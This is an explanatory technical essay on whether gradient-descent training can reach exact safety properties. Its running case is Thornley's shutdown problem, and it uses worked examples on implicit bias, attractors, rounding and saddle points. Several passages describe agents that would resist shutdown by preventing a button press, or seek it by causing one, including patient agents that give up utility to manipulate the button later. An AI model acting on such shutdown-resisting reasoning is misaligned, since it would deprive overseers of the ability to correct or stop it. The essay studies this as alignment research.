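# Can gradient descent reach exact safety properties? Implicit bias, attractors and measure-zero solutions

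## The argument that training cannot hit an exact safety target

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps until the network performs well. Some AI safety researchers have proposed properties, such as perfect indifference to shutdown, that a trained system would have only if some quantity took one exact value. A common objection is that training will almost never land on such a value, just as a dart almost never lands on the exact centre of a board. Yet gradient descent does move toward some exceptional points, such as classifiers with the widest possible margin between two classes, or weights of exactly zero. If it can reach those points, exactness alone does not make a safety property unreachable.

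### Training with two parameters

The adjustable numbers in a network are its *parameters*, or weights. Large language models have billions of them or more, and one complete setting of them all is a single point in a space with that many dimensions. The *loss* is the number that training reduces, computed from the model's outputs on training data. At each step of gradient descent, a program computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and moves the parameters θ a short way in the opposite direction:

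θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) works the same way but estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the data. Many developers add *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. The *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, including the step size and the batch size.

Suppose a model outputs the sum of its two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the correct output is 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, such as (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5). This line has *measure zero* in the plane, meaning that it has no area, so a point drawn from a continuous distribution over the plane has probability zero of falling on it.

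Suppose gradient descent starts at (3, 0) with a step size of 0.1. Each step cuts the gap between the sum and 2 by 40 percent. It also moves both parameters by the same amount, so their difference stays at 3 and they converge to (2.5, −0.5). Training converges to the line because the loss penalises every departure from it, even though a random draw has zero probability of landing there.

Gradient descent alone does not push the parameters toward w₁ = w₂. The loss is the same all along the line, and the update never changes the difference between the parameters, so a run ends with equal parameters only if it began with equal ones. For a random start, that has probability zero. Weight decay brings them closer together. If each step also shrinks both parameters by 1 percent, their difference shrinks by 1 percent too, falling from 3 to about 0.00013 after a thousand steps. The sum meanwhile settles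 near 1.95, a little short of the correct output.

### Safety on a knife edge

The best-known safety property of this exact kind comes from the *shutdown problem*. The problem is to design an agent that pursues its goals competently but shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, without trying to prevent or cause the pressing. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about why this is hard. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains in plain language what they imply. A *trajectory* is, roughly, the whole life of an agent up to shutdown, and an agent "prefers" one option to another if it reliably chooses it. If an agent has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, a slight improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. After a slight improvement to the short one, the agent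 may seek shutdown. We can be sure that it will do neither only when it ranks the two exactly equal. Thornley calls this target "a knife edge" and writes that "we'll rarely get it."

In Thornley's set-up, an agent can try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. The probability of a press is f, g or h respectively, with f < g < h. Let δ be the utility of staying on minus the utility of shutting down. For an agent that maximises expected utility, preventing a press beats leaving the button alone by (g − f)δ, and causing a press beats leaving it alone by −(h − g)δ. If δ is positive, however slightly, the agent tries to prevent the press; if δ is negative, it tries to cause one. It has no reason to touch the button only when δ = 0. Thornley's first theorem extends this result to a wider class of agents. A *knife-edge design* is a safety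 design that works only if an equality holds exactly.

For some agents, being indifferent to shutdown in every case is impossible, so no training method could produce it. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which can find from zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of a short trajectory and a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and its preferences are transitive and *complete* (whenever it lacks a preference between two options, it is exactly indifferent between them), it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* makes the same point with three outcomes. An agent that will give something up to move from one outcome to a better one while it is running cannot be indifferent between shutdown and each of those two outcomes.

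Knife-edge designs therefore have to give something up. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility, which varies to keep the utility of outcomes equal whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. In Thornley's terms, such an agent's ranking of two options depends on what other options are available. Thornley's own remedy gives up completeness and trains agents to lack a preference between options even when one is slightly improved. The measure-zero objection applies best to designs like Armstrong's, if a network has to learn the correcting term, because an exact solution exists but training might never reach it.

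### The four premises

Stated for the parameters of a network, the objection runs as follows.

1. The parameter settings that satisfy the required equality form a measure-zero set.
2. Training spreads its results continuously over parameter space, so that no measure-zero set receives any positive probability.
3. Training therefore misses the safe set with probability one.
4. A near miss is unsafe.

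The reasoning up to the third line has a close published counterpart, about a property unrelated to shutdown. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could give two different prompts exactly the same internal representation at the last token. They first show that these collisions occur only on a measure-zero set of parameters. The representation depends on the parameters through real-analytic functions, a very smooth class that includes polynomials and exponentials. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so if even one parameter setting gives two prompts different representations, the settings where they collide have measure zero. The usual random initialisations have a density, so a network starts outside the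 collision set with probability one. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space, but, apart from a negligible set of points, it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. After any finite number of steps, the distribution of parameters therefore still has a density and, with probability one, the network still has no collisions. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models.

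The same argument applies when δ replaces the distance between two representations. If δ is an analytic function of the parameters and is nonzero for at least one parameter setting, the settings where δ = 0 have measure zero, and a finite training run does not reach them.

Two related papers support the argument in more settings. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the claim about gradient steps to networks with piecewise analytic activations, such as ReLU, though it warns against certain step sizes. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) covers the optimisers SGD and Adam, but assumes that parameters are exact real numbers rather than the rounded values a computer stores.

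The first premise holds only for designs that rest all their safety on the equality, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that a safe design has to do so. Thornley's first theorem assumes that an agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tried to manipulate the button. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would violate that condition once a person had asked it to shut down, and would also take the request as evidence that carrying on might end badly. Such an agent could have slightly wrong preferences and still comply, so the safe settings would fill a region with nonzero volume. Thornley considers training an agent to be averse to manipulating the button but is pessimistic, because the concept of manipulation seems complex and nobody can yet confirm that such an aversion is general and strong enough.

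By the arithmetic above, the premise that a near miss is unsafe holds for every nonzero δ only if interfering with the button uses no resources. As Thornley grants, interfering usually takes time, energy or computation. If preventing a press lowers an expected-utility maximiser's utility by c, it will do so only when (g − f)δ is greater than c, so it leaves the button alone when δ is small enough.

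Thornley's third theorem weakens that reassurance for agents patient enough to give up some utility now for more later, as any useful agent plausibly must be. If such an agent has complete and transitive preferences, it will in some cases accept a loss at an earlier step to manipulate the button at a later one, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This holds even if the agent is exactly indifferent between a long trajectory and its cut-off version, because a worthwhile sacrifice produces a new long trajectory that the agent prefers to both. The premise is therefore strong for patient agents that can interfere with the button by giving up little utility, and weaker when they would have to give up a lot.

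### A broader claim about imperfect training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general case that training misses its target. They coin the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the common belief that training yields a model which actually satisfies its specified objective. In their formal version, the trained model is one of the functions that minimise the loss over the whole range of situations it will meet after deployment, out of all functions there are. They divide the gap between the trained model and that ideal into three parts, each measured by the loss after deployment:

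- *approximation error*, the gap between the ideal function and the best one that the network can represent, which arises because networks are finite;
- *estimation error*, the further gap between that best network and the one that minimises the loss on the training data, which arises because the data are a limited and often biased sample;
- *optimisation error*, the difference between the minimiser of the training loss and the network that the run actually delivers, which arises because computation is limited and developers often stop early.

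Maier and colleagues treat all three terms as zero or more, and conclude that one nonzero term is enough to refute the assumption. This is not quite right, because the optimisation error can be negative. A run that stops early can do better on new data than the exact minimiser of the training loss, which offsets some of the estimation error. But the total cannot fall below zero, and few people would expect it to be exactly zero for a realistic task such as image classification, where any classifier will misclassify some images.

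A positive total error shows that the trained model does not perfectly minimise the loss, but this does not rule out exact properties in general. It rules out a given property only if every model with that property would perfectly minimise the loss, and most exact properties do not meet that condition. In the two-parameter example, the point (2.5, −0.5) has zero loss but unequal parameters, while the run with weight decay approaches a point with equal parameters and positive loss. Similarly, a classifier can mislabel thousands of images while one of its weights is exactly zero. To show that training misses a particular equality, an objector has to examine how training moves in relation to that equality, which the total error does not measure.

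### Wrong goals and inexact goals

Most worries about training an AI system to have the right goals are not about exactness. *Misspecification* occurs when the loss or reward does not capture what the developers want. Maier and colleagues cite an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race. *Misgeneralisation* occurs when a model does well on its training data but has learned a pattern that fails elsewhere, like a vision model that associates insects with foliage and fails to recognise them on other backgrounds. Thornley lists both among the reasons why training may not produce an agent that does what people want. He adds that developers cannot check what an agent has learned, and that an agent might begin to work against them partway through training.

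The measure-zero objection would still apply if all these problems were solved. Suppose the reward correctly penalises any preference about the timing of shutdown, and the agent learns the intended lesson and applies it everywhere. If the agent values the long trajectory at 5.0001 and the short one at 5, it is still not exactly indifferent. Better rewards and more varied data are the natural remedies for a wrong goal, but they do not obviously eliminate such a small difference. The objection also applies even though indifference between two outcomes is simple to state, whereas human preferences are complex.

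Training can also reliably reach an exact value that is wrong. If someone had mistakenly recorded the correct output in the two-parameter example as 3, gradient descent would have converged just as precisely on the line w₁ + w₂ = 3.

### The attack on the continuity premise

The counterargument is aimed at the second premise, that training spreads its results continuously over parameter space. Nothing corrects a dart that drifts off the centre line, but training can reduce departures from an equality. The loss may penalise these departures, and the optimiser may reduce them even where the loss does not, as weight decay did for the two unequal parameters. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training method to pick particular solutions among many that fit the data equally well, without being explicitly told to. Where training pulls a wide region of starting points towards a thin set, the thinness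 of the set does not indicate how often training ends up there.

The closest published arguments to this reply are attacks on *counting arguments*, which infer that training will probably produce a certain kind of model because there are more models of that kind. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) parodies this reasoning with four-digit addition, which has 100 million possible problems. Of all the functions that correctly answer a training set of 992 problems, nearly every one gets most of the rest wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect a trained network to fail on new problems, yet networks generalise. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced classifiers with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53 percent accuracy on new data, where guessing gives 50. These classifiers were close in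 parameter space to the network that SGD found, which scored 98.5 percent on new data.

Thorstad similarly objects to a shutdown theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with its training. It follows that for every reward function that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one that disfavours it, and there are more of these when the agent has more alternatives to shutdown. Thorstad answers that models learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

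This helps less against the measure-zero objection than it might seem. A network that adds correctly on most new problems can usually tolerate small changes to its weights, so such networks fill a region with volume, and Belrose and Pope's case doesn't involve a measure-zero set. The objection also requires far weaker assumptions than a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show the problem with counting. The probability that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is drawn. But the probability that the chord is exactly a diameter is zero under all three methods. The measure-zero objection therefore doesn't depend on which continuous distribution is correct. A counterargument has to show that training does not preserve the distribution's continuity, and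 Nikolaou and colleagues seem to have proved that it does.

The two-parameter example shows how both can be right. With a step size of 0.25 instead of 0.1 and no weight decay, a single step of gradient descent moves every starting point exactly onto the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. A proof of continuity has to exclude step sizes like this one, which works for every starting point only because the example is so simple. With the ordinary step size, the distribution still has a density after any finite number of steps, as the theorem about transformers would suggest. But it also concentrates ever more tightly around the line, and in the limit it lies on it. A guarantee that covers every finite step therefore puts no lower bound on the remaining distance. In the tests on language models, the distances between the representations of different prompts stayed well above zero, plausibly because ordinary training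 does little to push different prompts towards the same representation.

The counterargument is directed at the continuity premise. The objection needs that premise to hold in the limit of training as well as after a finite number of steps, and the counterargument is that it fails in the limit. The measure-zero premise and the claim that a near miss is unsafe are not in dispute, and the step from the first two premises to a certain miss is valid. The failure of continuity has to be shown separately for each property. In the example, it holds for the sum of the parameters, but for their equality only with weight decay. Even with weight decay, the difference between the parameters after a thousand steps is about 0.00013, not zero. If that number were an agent's δ, the agent would still block the button if it could do so without losing anything.

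## What it means for training to reach an exact solution

A training run can approach an exact value forever without reaching it, land on it after finitely many steps, or start there and never leave. The one-parameter loss L(θ) = θ² shows all three, with θ = 0 as the exact value. The gradient is 2θ, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − 2η. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8. A run from θ = 1 is at about 0.107 after ten steps and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after a hundred, but it never reaches zero. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier is 0, so every run lands on zero in one step. With either step size, a run that starts at zero stays there because the gradient is zero.

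Even if a run stays at a value when it starts there, runs that start elsewhere may not reach it. For example, the loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 has a peak at 0 and minima at 1 and −1. The gradient at the peak is zero, so a run that starts exactly there does not move. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.001 converges to 1, and its distance from zero grows by about 10 percent per step at first.

### Invariant sets and attractors

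An *invariant set* is a set of parameter values that training never leaves once it is inside. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) gives a strict version for SGD, in which a run that starts in the set must stay there with probability one, whatever the step size, batch size and choice of batches. The point θ = 0 is invariant for both losses above, but runs that start near it converge to it under one loss and move away from it under the other.

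An *attractor* is an invariant set toward which training moves from nearby starting points. A chapter of lecture notes on dynamical systems, *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), makes this precise for a map G that is applied again and again, as a gradient step is. A closed set A is attracting if it meets three conditions:

- *Invariance:* G maps A onto itself.
- *Stability:* for any neighbourhood of A, however small, there is a smaller one from which no run ever leaves the first.
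- *Attraction:* A has a neighbourhood from which every run converges to A.

In the two-parameter example with loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², training without weight decay never changes the difference between the parameters. The line w₁ = w₂ is therefore invariant and stable, but it does not attract. With weight decay, it meets all three conditions.

Mathematicians also use looser definitions. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, drops the stability condition. He requires that the starting points that end up at the set have positive measure, and that no smaller closed set attracts the same starting points. A reply to the measure-zero objection needs at least this much, because the objection is that a random start has no chance of ending on the set. The word "attractor" implies no purpose. According to the lecture notes, it describes only where typical runs go, though some evolutionary biologists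 objected that it suggests a mechanism that steers evolution.

Attractors survive small changes to the update rule, but they can move. *Attraction and Repulsion* proves that if a map has a bounded attractor, every map close enough to it has an attractor near the original one. For example, adding 0.02θ to the loss θ² moves the attractor from 0 to −0.01. Training converges as reliably as before, but to the wrong value. A knife-edge design therefore needs an attractor exactly at the required value.

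### Why a finite run misses the set

The objection has a short proof when the loss is smooth and the step is small enough. Suppose the gradient changes by at most a constant K times the distance moved, so that ‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖ for any two points θ and θ′. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the step size η is below 1/K, one gradient step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse.

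Two runs that are at different points can never merge. Suppose a step takes θ and θ′ to the same place. Then θ − θ′ = η(∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)), so ‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ ηK‖θ − θ′‖. Since ηK is less than 1, θ and θ′ must already be the same point. A step also can't flatten a region to zero volume. The step's derivative is I − ηH, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are 1 − ηλ for each eigenvalue λ of H, and they are all positive when η is below 1/K.

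Now let A be any measure-zero set, and draw the starting point θ₀ from a distribution with a density. The run is in A after T steps only if θ₀ belongs to the set of points that T steps carry into A. Smooth inverses turn measure-zero sets into measure-zero sets, so

P(θ_T ∈ A) = P(θ₀ ∈ G⁻ᵀ(A)) = 0,

where G⁻ᵀ(A) is that set of starting points. The probability that the run touches A at any step at all is also zero, because a countable collection of measure-zero sets still has measure zero.

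In both examples, a step size equal to the limit reaches an exact solution in one step. For the loss θ², K is 2 and the limit is 0.5, which sends every run to zero. For the two-parameter loss, K is 4 and the limit is 0.25, which puts every starting point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2.

Larger steps rarely help a run land exactly on a measure-zero set. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, prove that for any twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every step size, measure-zero sets still have zero probability after any number of steps. At a given point, a step flattens space only if the determinant of I − ηH is zero, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian of the loss. This determinant is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so only finitely many step sizes make it zero at that point. So for almost every step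 size, the points where this happens have measure zero.

The kinks in ReLU networks don't change this conclusion. The result for these networks in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* also holds for SGD with any batches, and for step sizes that follow a schedule fixed in advance.

The proof assumes that the starting point is drawn at random from a distribution with a density. It doesn't cover a run in which the developer gives w₁ and w₂ the same starting value, because that run starts on the line w₁ = w₂.

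### Why the limit can still lie on it

Suppose gradient descent minimizes the loss θ² with step size 0.1, from a starting point uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. After t steps, θ is uniformly distributed between −0.8ᵗ and 0.8ᵗ. After a hundred steps this interval is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ wide, and the probability that θ is exactly zero is still zero. In the limit the interval shrinks to a point, and θ is zero with probability one. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out only collapsing a region to zero volume in a single step, because each step here leaves the interval 80 percent as wide as before.

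Attractors normally have zero volume. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, volumes in dissipative systems (roughly, those that lose energy) shrink exponentially, so their attractors have no volume.

How close a finite run gets to a minimum depends on the shape of the loss nearby. Lee and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks exponentially when the gradient is steep enough relative to the remaining loss, as it is for θ². For flatter minima, their bound shrinks much more slowly. With the loss θ⁴, a run that starts at 1 with a step size of 0.1 is at about 0.11 after a hundred steps and 0.001 after a million. If a safety property allows an error of at most one in a billion, ordinary training would reach it quickly with θ² but never in practice with θ⁴.

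### Updates that land exactly

A kink at the minimum of the loss isn't enough to make gradient descent land exactly there. With the loss |θ| and a fixed step size of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. Only runs that start at a whole multiple of 0.1 land on zero.

Training can land exactly on a thin set from a range of starting points only if an update sends a whole region to that set. Suppose the loss is (θ + 1)² and the program replaces any negative θ with zero after each step. With a step size of 0.1, a run from 0.5 moves to 0.2. The next step would take it to −0.04, so the program sets it to zero, where it stays. Every start between 0 and 0.25 reaches zero in a single step. Soft-thresholding, an update used with some penalties on weight size, also sends an interval of values to zero. The proof does not apply to such updates,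 because they are not invertible.

A process can land exactly on a point that repels its neighbours. Milnor describes a map that sends every number outside the interval from −1 to 1 directly to zero, but roughly quadruples the distance from zero of numbers very close to it.

### What rounding changes

A computer stores each weight as one of finitely many numbers, so a training run has to end at one of finitely many points. Like any finite set, these points have measure zero, but the run always ends at one of them, so measure zero no longer implies probability zero.

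The effect is easiest to see in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format common in AI training. It keeps 8 significant bits, so the closest representable numbers on either side of a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away. If a program adds each update directly to a bf16 weight and rounds to the nearest representable number, any update smaller than |w|/512 leaves the weight unchanged, as Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*.

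Rounding can stop a run short of an exact value or make it land there. For example, a bf16 run on the loss (θ − 1)² from θ = 2 with a step size of 0.1 stalls at about 1.016, because the next update is less than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers. With a step size of 0.3, the run reaches exactly 1 after six steps, whereas in exact arithmetic it would only approach 1. Xia, Massei and colleagues (2022) analyse this kind of stalling in *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*. They prove that it helps to round up or down at random, with probabilities set by how close each neighbour is, so that small updates sometimes take effect.

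In large models, rounding produces many exact equalities, but they are less useful. Singh examined 40 published fine-tuned versions of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, whose trainable weights were stored mostly in bf16. In the median model, 22 percent of the entries in six weight matrices were bit-for-bit identical to those in the original model. For a model trained from scratch, the figure was 0.1 percent. The matching weights had not moved, so this kind of exactness preserves a property the model already has but does not give it a new one.

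A more precise number format loses fewer updates to rounding. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that 1.16 percent of weights changed in the first round of reinforcement learning in bf16, compared with 9.21 percent in fp16, which keeps three more significant bits. Many developers keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and round it only for computation. Small updates then add up in the copy until the rounded weight changes, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes.

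Rounding could even make an agent indifferent between a short trajectory with utility 5 and a long one with utility 5.0001. Near 5, bf16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so the format stores both utilities as 5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the agent would prefer the long trajectory. Developers could hardly rely on rounding to produce this indifference, because a trained network might not store the two utilities as separate numbers.

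### Exceptional points that repel

Training does not tend towards every exceptional point. A *critical point* is one where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there if it starts there. It is a *strict saddle* if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start, with a step size below 1/K, has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle.

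They illustrate the result with the loss x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a strict saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and, while y is small, multiplies y by about 1.1. A run from (1, 0) converges to the saddle. A run from (1, 0.001) approaches the saddle at first, but y keeps growing and the run converges to (0, 1). The equality y = 0 is therefore invariant and exact, but training moves away from it when y starts slightly off zero.

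The proof reuses the smooth-map argument. Near a strict saddle, the points from which a run can converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. A run that converges to the saddle must reach this surface after some number of steps, and for any given number of steps, the starting points that reach it have measure zero. The argument does not apply to an attractor, because all points close enough to an attractor converge to it.

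*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) later extended the result to several other training methods and to saddles that are not isolated from one another. Musat and Boumal removed the limit on the step size and proved the result for almost all step sizes. They also gave a counterexample showing that some step sizes must be excluded. Its loss is shaped like a saddle near the origin and like a bowl farther out. With a step size of exactly 1, every run that starts more than two units from the origin lands on the saddle in one step, but a slight change to the step size prevents this.

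The saddle also has to be strict. Musat and Boumal give the example of the loss x³, which has zero slope and zero curvature at zero. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.5 slowly approaches zero, while a run that starts just below zero moves away. Zero is therefore an attractor in Milnor's sense, but it isn't stable. Even when the saddle is strict, escape can be slow. Musat and Boumal cite a proof that gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to leave some regions with nonzero volume. Chen and colleagues found that gradient noise can also draw SGD toward some saddles. Saddle avoidance is thus a result about where plain gradient descent ends up, and a run that stops early may still be near a saddle.

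### Exact behaviour from inexact weights

The sets discussed so far have been sets of weights, but a safety property usually concerns what a system does. Many systems turn continuous scores into discrete choices, so a choice can be exactly right even when the weights are not. Suppose a classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and on some input the top two scores are 0.7 and 0.3. A change in the weights that moves each score by less than 0.2 cannot change the label. If no input on a finite list has a tie for the top score, then every input on the list keeps its label throughout an open region of weights, which has nonzero volume.

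Which weights make a classifier exactly right depends on the inputs it must label. Suppose a classifier with one weight w labels a number x "large" if wx is greater than 1, and it should apply this label only to numbers above 2.5. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correct weights form an interval, containing every w greater than 1/3 and at most 1/2. If the inputs are all real numbers, the only correct weight is 0.4.

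An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone because it would lose more than it gained by interfering makes the same choice across a whole range of δ. A rule that picks the top-scoring option protects clear preferences like this one from small errors. It doesn't protect exact indifference, because a change in just one of the tied scores breaks the tie. If a system instead chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its scores, giving two options exactly equal probability is again a measure-zero condition.

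### Many weight settings, one function

Different weights can also compute the same function. In *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) use a model that multiplies its input by the product u·v. Doubling u and halving v leaves the product unchanged, so each function corresponds to a curve of weight settings. An equality between weights may therefore have no effect on behaviour. In small ReLU networks they trained with SGD, the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit became almost equal in size, as their theory predicts. The function does not require this balance, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

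A curve still has no area, so this kind of *degeneracy*, in which many weight settings compute one function, does not by itself give a function a positive probability. In ReLU networks, however, some functions can have positive probability. Consider a unit that outputs v·max(0, wx + b) for inputs between 0 and 1. If b and w + b are both negative, the unit outputs exactly zero for every input and every value of v. If w and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, this happens with probability 37.5 percent. If tanh, which is smooth, replaces the ReLU, the output is zero on the whole interval only when v is zero or when w and b both are, which has probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues accordingly list non-smooth activations among the ways to break their guarantee. If a network's preference about shutdown depended entirely on a ReLU unit that always outputs zero, the network would be exactly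 indifferent over a region of weight settings with positive volume, because information about shutdown would not affect its choices. For networks like this, the objection's premise that exact solutions have measure zero is false.

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* studies how degeneracy affects learning. It measures the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. Without degeneracy, λ is half the number of parameters, and degeneracy can make it much smaller. For example, if u and v range from −1 to 1, the loss u² + v² is below 0.0001 in about 0.008 percent of the square, while the loss (uv)², which is zero wherever u or v is zero, is below 0.0001 in 5.6 percent. Degenerate solutions can therefore take up far more of the space of nearly optimal weights than one would expect from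 the number of parameters.

The theory helps less with exact targets than it may appear to. In both examples, the weights with exactly zero loss have no area, so the theory can explain why a near miss is more likely, but not how an exact hit could happen. Its main results concern Bayesian learning, which scores all possible weight settings by how well they explain the data. Gradient descent instead follows a single path and need not visit regions in proportion to their volume. The theory also measures closeness to a solution by the loss. If an agent gets the same loss whether it slightly prefers staying on, slightly prefers shutting down or is exactly indifferent, the region of low loss does not narrow around indifference, and its volume gives no reason to expect training to end there.

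## Minimum-norm and maximum-margin solutions

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. Implicit bias is gradient descent's tendency to find some of these fits rather than others, and it is best understood in two cases. In linear regression, gradient descent can find the fit with the smallest *norm*, the length of the weight vector. In linear classification, it finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Both solutions are rare among the possible fits. Without weight decay, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin boundary from every starting point, but it reaches the smallest-norm fit only from some.

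### Linear regression keeps part of its starting point

A linear regression model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and correct output 5. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², which is zero all along the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Its gradient is

∇L = 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2).

This vector is always a multiple of (1, 2), so every step moves at right angles to the line of solutions. A run from (0, 0) can only reach multiples of (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2), the only multiple on the line. A run from (1, 0) can only reach points of the form (1 + k, 2k). The loss is zero when 1 + 5k = 5, so k is 0.8 and the run ends at (1.8, 1.6). Both end points fit the example perfectly, but (1, 2) has a norm of about 2.24, the smallest on the line, while (1.8, 1.6) has a norm of about 2.41.

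*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument. The gradient of a linear model's loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only reach points that differ from its start by such a sum. Exactly one of those points has zero loss, and it is the zero-loss point closest to the start. If the run starts at zero, this is also the solution with the smallest norm. The result holds for any step size and any choice of batches, provided the run converges to zero loss.

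Lecture notes by Sutherland (2025), *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, state the end point as a formula. If the rows of X are the training inputs, none of them a combination of the others, and y holds the correct outputs, a run from w₀ ends at

w∞ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y + (I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X)w₀.

The first term is the minimum-norm solution. The second is the part of the starting point that is orthogonal to every training input, and training never changes it.

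In the example, gradient descent never changes 2w₁ − w₂, which is 0 for the run from the origin and 2 for the run from (1, 0). The line 2w₁ = w₂ is therefore invariant but does not attract other runs, like the line w₁ = w₂ in the earlier two-parameter example, and only a run that starts on it ends at the minimum-norm point. Random starts produce end points spread continuously along the line of solutions, as expected from the measure-zero objection. The common statement that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution is true only if the developer chooses a suitable starting point, such as the origin.

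Training from a small random start ends close to the minimum-norm solution. From (0.01, 0), for example, the run ends about 0.009 away from (1, 2), but further training does not reduce that distance. In a larger model with 1,000 weights, 100 independent training examples and a random start that has the same variance in every direction, about 90 percent of the start's squared length remains after training, on average.

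### Weight decay turns the minimum-norm solution into an attractor

Weight decay removes the component left over from the initial weights, as it did in the earlier example. With a step size of 0.05 and a shrinkage of 1 percent per step, a run starting at (1, 0) brings 2w₁ − w₂ from 2 down to about 0.00009 in a thousand steps, so the line 2w₁ = w₂ is now an attractor.

The fit is again slightly off, since the run settles at about (0.98, 1.96), where w₁ + 2w₂ is 4.90 instead of 5. If the developer then turns weight decay off, twenty more steps bring the sum back to almost exactly 5 without changing 2w₁ − w₂, and the run ends within 0.00004 of (1, 2). Weaker weight decay distorts the fit less but takes longer to remove the leftover from the starting weights. At 0.1 percent per step, the run settles at (0.998, 1.996), but the removal takes ten times as many steps.

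This delay is one explanation of *grokking*, in which a model starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained a two-weight model to add numbers from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights started at (−1, 1) and reached about (0, 2) within roughly ten steps. These weights fit the example but get other sums wrong. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved them along the line of solutions to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. Musat proves that, for vanishingly small step sizes and weight decay, a network that has fitted its data moves along the zero-loss set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

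Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that linear regression with many more weights than examples can go through the same stages, and that a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes an experiment on a small model with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. The training loss was close to zero by time 100, but the norm began to fall only around time 10,000 and reached its minimum at about 100,000.

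### Why logistic loss leads to the widest margin

In binary classification, each example has an input x and a label y, which is 1 or −1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. The score y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The *logistic loss* on an example is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), which is close to e^(−y(w·x)) when the score is large. The data are *separable* if some w classifies every example correctly. In that case the loss has no minimum, because doubling such a w always reduces it. Training makes the weights grow without limit, but the predictions depend only on their direction.

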